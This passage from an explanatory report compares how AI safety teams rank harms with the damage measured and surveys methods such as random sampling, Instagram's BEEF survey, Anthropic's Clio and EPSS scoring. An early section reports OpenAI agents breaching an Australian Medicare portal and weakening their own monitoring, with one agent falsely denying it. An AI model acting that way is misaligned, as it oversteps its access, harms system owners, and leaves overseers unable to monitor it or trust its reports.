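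The most serious effects outside the company were intrusions into other organisations' systems. In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the government learned of it only in September, and that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Both judgements seem fair, because an agent that can enter a health database by mistake could do much worse damage there.

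The 19 disclosed cases are much better evidence that agents can get past particular safeguards than of how often they do, because we don't know how many tasks the agents carried out.

The damage may have been low partly because OpenAI monitors its agents and had tightened its controls over the summer. But ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken that monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. If this became common, the number of recorded cases could fall even as misbehaviour increased.

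The attention in 2026 was greater than the damage so far would justify, but it was reasonable because near misses had shown what could go wrong before the worst version of it happened. In the other five cases, people had to argue from forecasts or wait for victims. The delay in telling the Australian government was a separate failure. For three months, the people who ran the portal couldn't check what the agent had reached or look for the same weakness elsewhere.

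### The six cases compared

The table separates AI-made child abuse images from the Grok episode, because the verdicts on them differ.

| Harm | When attention rose | Damage measured outside the news | Could prevention explain a low figure? | Attention compared with damage so far | Reasonable at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election deepfakes | January 2024 | Under 1% of the misinformation Meta's fact-checkers rated | Partly, but deceivers had cheap alternatives | Too much | Yes as a precaution, no as the main threat |
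| AI-made child abuse images | 2023, and more widely in July 2025 | 8,029 images and videos at the IWF in 2025 | Unlikely, and analysts may miss some | Right harm, inflated number | Yes, but few people checked the number |
| Sexual deepfakes on Grok | January 2026 | About 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, on a broad definition | The figure isn't low | Too late | No, since X could have tested the feature first |
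| AI-assisted fraud | By late 2024 | $893 million in 2025, possibly too high or too low | Unlikely, since total losses rose | Too little on investment scams | Partly, but counting began late |
| Chatbots and users in crisis | October 2024, and more widely in August 2025 | About 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week with signs of suicidal planning, with the harm from chatbots unknown | The figure isn't low | Too late | No, since OpenAI had warning signs |
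| Help with biological weapons | 2023 | No recorded deaths, and no significant help in the 2025 trial | Impossible to tell, because attacks were already so rare | Far more than the damage | Yes, because an outbreak is irreversible |
| Agents outside their instructions | Summer 2026 | 19 cases OpenAI disclosed, with minor direct effects in the Medicare breach | Partly, but some agents weakened the monitoring | More than the damage | Yes, because near misses showed the danger |

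## How can a team test and correct its own ranking?

OpenAI did not publish an estimate of how many ChatGPT users were in crisis until October 2025, and the FBI did not start counting AI-related fraud until that year. A safety team can avoid such delays by measuring harms before anyone complains. It can also check whether the harms at the top of an old ranking did the most damage, although few AI harms have good enough records for that.

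### Counting harm in a random sample

The simplest method is to have reviewers read randomly chosen conversations and count how many contain the harm. Complaints and headlines don't affect which conversations reviewers read, so the sample doesn't favour vivid harms the way incident databases do. Meta's prevalence figures come from samples like this.

The accuracy depends mainly on how many harmful cases turn up. With 100 cases, the estimate will usually be within about 20% of the truth. Finding that many is easy for common harms and almost impossible for rare ones:

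| Share of conversations with the harm | Conversations needed to find about 100 cases | Reading time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 330 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 3,300 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | 100 million | 3.3 million hours |

In an earlier example, a service had 100 million conversations a month, and one in a million ended in a forged payment. To find all 100 forged payments, about 1,700 people would have to read for a year. If reviewers read only 10,000 conversations, they would have a 99% chance of finding no forged payments. A clean sample of that size only rules out rates above about three in 10,000, so the team couldn't rule out 30,000 forged payments a month.

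A team can improve its odds of finding rare harms by sampling from conversations that software has flagged. Suppose the software flags 100,000 conversations, including 80 of the 100 forged payments. A random sample of 10,000 flagged conversations would contain about eight of them. The other 20 are among the 99.9 million unflagged conversations, and a sample of the same size from those would almost certainly include none. The team would therefore learn a fair amount about the cases its software catches but almost nothing about the ones it misses. Meta's practice of reviewing some uncertain posts in order to learn has the same limitation.

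Reviewers' mistakes also matter more when a harm is rare. If they wrongly flag one in 10,000 harmless conversations as involving a forged payment, reading all 100 million conversations would produce 10,000 false cases and 100 real ones. For rare, severe harms, it's usually better to look where the harm leaves a trace, such as payments that customers dispute.

### Asking users what happened to them

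Reviewers can only count the problems that their rules define. Arturo Bejar led Facebook's work on user safety until 2015 and returned in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram. *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023) states that well over 90% of the problems users were reporting before he left in 2015 broke no company rule. In half of the experiences that teenagers rated as most intense, the content looked harmless to an outsider.

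Instagram looked for such harms in the summer of 2021 with a survey called BEEF, short for Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework. Instagram (2024) describes it in internal slides that became public as a court exhibit. The survey covered 22 kinds of bad experience and asked each person in a random sample about five of them. For each one, people could answer that it had happened in the past seven days, earlier or never. Tansa's *Uploaded and Re-Uploaded* reports 270,000 responses.

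About 52% of respondents had at least one of their five experiences in the past week. Bejar told Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that a similar share had had a "bad or harmful experience". That description overstates the harm, because the 22 experiences included seeing too many ads and having the app crash.

The answers about particular harms are more useful. Among users aged 13 to 15, 13% had received an unwanted sexual advance on Instagram in the past week. Bejar had first given Zuckerberg a figure of 24.4%, but in notes released with the emails, Bejar (2023), in *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents*, explains that this figure covered only teenagers who had reported at least one bad experience. This matches the slides, where 54.1% of that age group had reported one, since 54.1% of 24.4% is 13.2%. The corrected figure is still about one teenager in eight, though a third of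 all respondents quit before the question about age and may have differed from the rest.

Bejar also told Zuckerberg that only 1% of users with a bad experience reported it, and that only 2% of those who reported it got the content taken down. A team that ranked harms by user reports would see only 1% of these experiences, and that sample probably wouldn't be representative.

Across all ages in the survey, 69% of people who had received unwanted advances said they happened in private messages, and 94% said the sender was a stranger. Restricting messages from strangers would therefore probably help more than reviewing more public posts.

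### Why the survey and prevalence figures look so different

Meta has said that only ten or 11 of every 10,000 views on its services are of hate speech. But in TRIPS, an older Meta survey of such problems, 19.3% of Instagram users said they had witnessed hate speech or discrimination. Social Media Today reports that 33 American states cited this gap in a complaint as evidence that Meta had misrepresented how well its moderation worked.

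The two figures can both be right. TRIPS normally covers experiences from the past seven days. If one view in 1,000 is hate speech and it is spread evenly, someone who sees 215 posts a week has a 19% chance of seeing at least one hateful post. Many people surely see more posts than that, but hate speech isn't spread evenly, so some users see a lot of it and others none. One user in five can see hate speech every week even when it makes up a tiny share of views, and a company that publishes only that share makes the problem sound smaller.

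Users and companies also define harm differently. Bejar wrote to Zuckerberg that Meta didn't know how much of what users experienced as harassment or racism broke its rules, and asked whether the rules might cover only a single-digit percentage of it. Meta could find out by asking survey respondents to identify the post they mean and having reviewers check it against the rules. One of the TRIPS team's stated goals was to link answers to specific content.

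Self-reported surveys can mislead, because people misremember dates and interpret questions differently, and the 24.4% figure shows that a company can misread even a very large survey. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, called such surveys "notoriously problematic" in a 2025 deposition, according to Claims Journal (2026). But the errors would have to be enormous for a harm that 13% of young teenagers report to be a small problem, and they matter less when a team asks the same question every six months and tracks the change.

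A more serious weakness is that surveys miss some victims. A user who has died can't answer, and a customer who hasn't noticed a forged payment will answer "never". To learn about scams, a chatbot company would have to survey the public rather than its users, because the scammers use the chatbot and the victims only receive the messages.

Survey results can also become evidence in court, which gives companies a reason not to run surveys. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports that jurors ordered Meta to pay $375 million in March 2026, after finding that it had knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation. A judge added $567 million in August. Meta says it will appeal and that it has been transparent about the problems. Bejar wants regulators to require companies to measure and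 publish these harms, which would remove the advantage of not knowing about them.

### From survey answers to a ranking

Instagram ranked experiences by multiplying the share of users who had each one by how often they had it. Seeing too many ads ranked first, followed by seeing other people being bullied. Few people would want a safety team to start with ads, which shows the weakness of ranking by frequency alone. TRIPS also records how intense an experience was, which gives a team at least a rough measure of severity.

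BEEF also compared ordinary users with a holdout group, who hadn't received Instagram's recent changes, to test whether those changes had helped. Ordinary users were less likely to report disturbing violence but more likely to worry about how Instagram used their data. A team needs this kind of comparison to estimate what share of a harm a project averts, and most teams have to guess that share.

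Holdouts need many people. Instagram wanted to detect differences of one percentage point. For an experience that 13% of people have, that takes about 18,000 answers in each group by the usual statistical standards. Detecting a change in a rare harm would take far more. It would also be wrong to withhold a promising safeguard against suicide just to measure its effect.

### Finding uses nobody was looking for

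Reviewers and survey writers mostly find what they have thought to ask about. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system Anthropic built to search more widely. A model summarises each conversation without its private details, software groups similar summaries, and a model then names and describes each group. Analysts browse the groups, arranged under broad headings, without needing to read the conversations. To protect privacy, the system drops groups with too few conversations or accounts, and a model checks the descriptions for anything that could identify someone.

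Tamkin and colleagues tested the system on 19,476 invented conversations and found that it reconstructed their topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. People would need about 3,300 hours to read that many at two minutes each.

Anthropic used the system on real conversations and found a network of automated accounts using the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines. A large group of nearly identical requests for web articles looks suspicious, even though a single one looks innocent. Anthropic banned the accounts. It also used the system to find topics on which its existing safety software flagged too much or too little.

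The method can also help with slow harms. *Who's in Charge? (2026)* used it to study whether Claude might distort people's beliefs, values or actions. Software screened about 1.5 million interactions from one week in December 2025 and selected 7.35% for closer analysis. This percentage isn't a rate of harm, because the screen only picked out interactions worth checking.

Anthropic renamed its Clio system Anthropic Insights in August 2026, according to an update on the web page for *Clio* (2024). The company has also let outsiders choose some of the questions the system is used to study. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each analysed about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. They saw only grouped results, which Anthropic reviewed first. Letting outsiders choose questions makes it harder for a company to overlook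 an awkward harm, but these researchers still depended on Anthropic for access.

Rare harms are a problem here as well. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) gives the example of a system that drops groups of fewer than 50 conversations. With that minimum, a sample of 100,000 would miss a use that makes up one conversation in 10,000, because it would contain only about ten examples. Lowering the minimum would weaken privacy protection, and *CLIOPATRA* is a study of how to extract private information from such summaries. A larger sample is safer. Anthropic would have to analyse about 50 million conversations to collect 50 examples of a one-in-a-million use, which would cost about $24,000 at the 2024 price. That is cheap, but it only works if the 50 conversations are similar enough to form a group.

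The system also shows what people ask for but not what they do with the answer. A scammer's request for a friendly letter to a pensioner looks like a request from a grandchild. The 2024 study left out business customers, so it would have missed a shopping agent that a retailer had built on Claude.

### How software security checks its scores

Software security has a record of which known flaws attackers go on to use, and most AI harms have no similar record. Researchers publish a list of the flaws, and security companies detect the attacks. Anyone who publishes a score for those flaws can therefore check how well it predicted the attacks.

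The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses data on past attacks to estimate the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* compares the two on about 239,000 flaws, using attacks recorded over 30 days in early 2025:

| Rule | Share of all flaws to fix | Approximate number | Share of exploited flaws covered | Share of fixes that dealt with an exploited flaw |
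|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix everything with a CVSS score of 7 or more | 50.7% | 121,000 | 74.6% | 6% |
| Fix the flaws with the highest EPSS forecasts | 6% | 14,000 | About the same | 47% |

Ranking by forecast gave about the same protection as the severity score for less than an eighth of the work. The severity score did help, since fixing half of the flaws at random would have covered only half of the exploited ones. But 94% of the fixes made under the severity rule went to flaws that nobody was seen exploiting that month. This has been true for years. Roytman and Jacobs (2019), in *Predictive Vulnerability Scoring System*, put the share of useful fixes under the same rule at 5–7%.

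The comparison is a little unfair to CVSS, which measures how bad an attack would be rather than how likely it is. EPSS predicts likelihood but ignores damage, so it gives the same score to two equally likely attacks even if one defaces a website and the other shuts down a hospital. A company would do better to calculate expected harm by multiplying the EPSS forecast by the damage an attack would do to its own systems.

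Empirical Security develops EPSS and sells support for it, so it has an interest in the result. But it tested the forecasts against later attacks, which makes the test hard to rig. A bigger concern is that the record includes only detected attacks. Empirical Security's *EPSS* explains that adding malware data changed the scores, so a company that fixed every vulnerability above a set probability could see its workload change without changing its rule.

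Forecasts can also lose accuracy over time, as the previous version of EPSS slowly did over two years. The early 2025 figures predate models such as Astra that can turn known flaws into working attacks. If AI lets attackers exploit flaws they used to ignore, forecasts based on older attacks could miss those flaws until new data arrive.

### What AI teams can copy

A team can run the same check on its own grades if the harm leaves a record. Suppose it grades 1,000 reported flaws in the shopping agent and marks 100 of them as urgent. Six months later, 50 of the 1,000 have cost customers money, and the team had marked 20 of those 50, or 40%, as urgent. It can then look for something the 30 it missed have in common. Anthropic could similarly check whether the jailbreaks it grades as most dangerous are the ones that people later use to do harm.

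Engineers usually fix the urgent flaws first, so successful prevention can look like a false alarm, as with the invoice filter. Software security largely avoids this problem because attackers keep using a flaw against companies that haven't fixed it. An AI developer may be the only company with a particular flaw, so it should keep counting blocked attempts after the repair.

The lesson applies best to scams, forged payments and jailbreaks, which happen often and leave traces. It applies much less well to emotional dependence, which is hard to date and has no agreed test. It fails for catastrophes, because a team has to act before it can see which ones occur. The EPSS result shows that a severity score is a poor substitute for a forecast in a field with thousands of outcomes a month to learn from, but it doesn't show that severity matters little for AI harms.

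### Keeping headlines from setting the order

Measurement doesn't help if managers ignore it. Bejar says Meta used metrics to set priorities and even to decide how many people worked in a department. But Instagram adopted only some of his team's proposals for regular measurement and goals, and he says Zuckerberg never replied to his email about the survey. A team also needs rules for when evidence or a news story will change its plans.

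A team can write its criteria for changing priorities before a crisis. For example, it might agree to move staff if a search of its own records finds 50 similar cases, or one death. When a story breaks, people can then debate whether the facts meet the criteria instead of how alarming the story is. OpenAI's early definition of Critical cyber abilities helped it in this way with Astra. But written criteria can also lock in a mistake, as OpenAI's strict threshold for police referrals may have done before the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

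Fixed review dates give a team a chance to correct such mistakes. Instagram designed BEEF to track progress every half-year. Regular reviews also prompt the team to consider dull harms, and they let a manager tell a worried executive that a problem will be properly reviewed in March. But they can easily become a formality. If a team reassigns no one after four reviews in a row, the measurements probably aren't affecting decisions.

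A team can handle unforeseen harms more easily if it keeps some staff free. Suppose two people held in reserve could have averted 6,000 units of harm a year on ordinary projects. If there's a 50% chance each year of a new harm on which an immediate start would avert an extra 20,000 units, the reserve averts an average of 10,000 units a year. It stops being worthwhile if the chance is below 30%, so a team should check how often it has had such surprises. In quiet months, the reserve can do studies that might change the ranking, which also makes it look less idle to someone looking for savings. In Facebook's queue simulation, waits grew sevenfold as reviewers ran out of spare time. This supports keeping some slack, although the simulation was about reviewing posts, not choosing projects.

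Finally, a team can record its reason whenever news coverage changes its ranking. A useful note would include what the story added to the team's own data, which work will stop, and when someone will check the result. The notes also have to remain available after the people who wrote them leave. Before 2015, Bejar's group improved a tool for bullied teenagers, raising the completion rate among 13- and 14-year-olds from 11% to 82%. When he returned four years later, the tool was gone and nobody on Instagram's safety team knew about the work.

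There is little evidence that any of these rules improves a ranking. It comes mostly from single cases like these, with no comparison to a similar team that lacked the rule. A company could collect better evidence by picking a harm at random from lower down its list each time it moved staff in response to a news story, and giving that harm the same amount of work as the one in the news. After a year or two, it could compare how much harm each kind of project had averted. If the randomly chosen projects did as well, following the news had not helped the team choose where to work.
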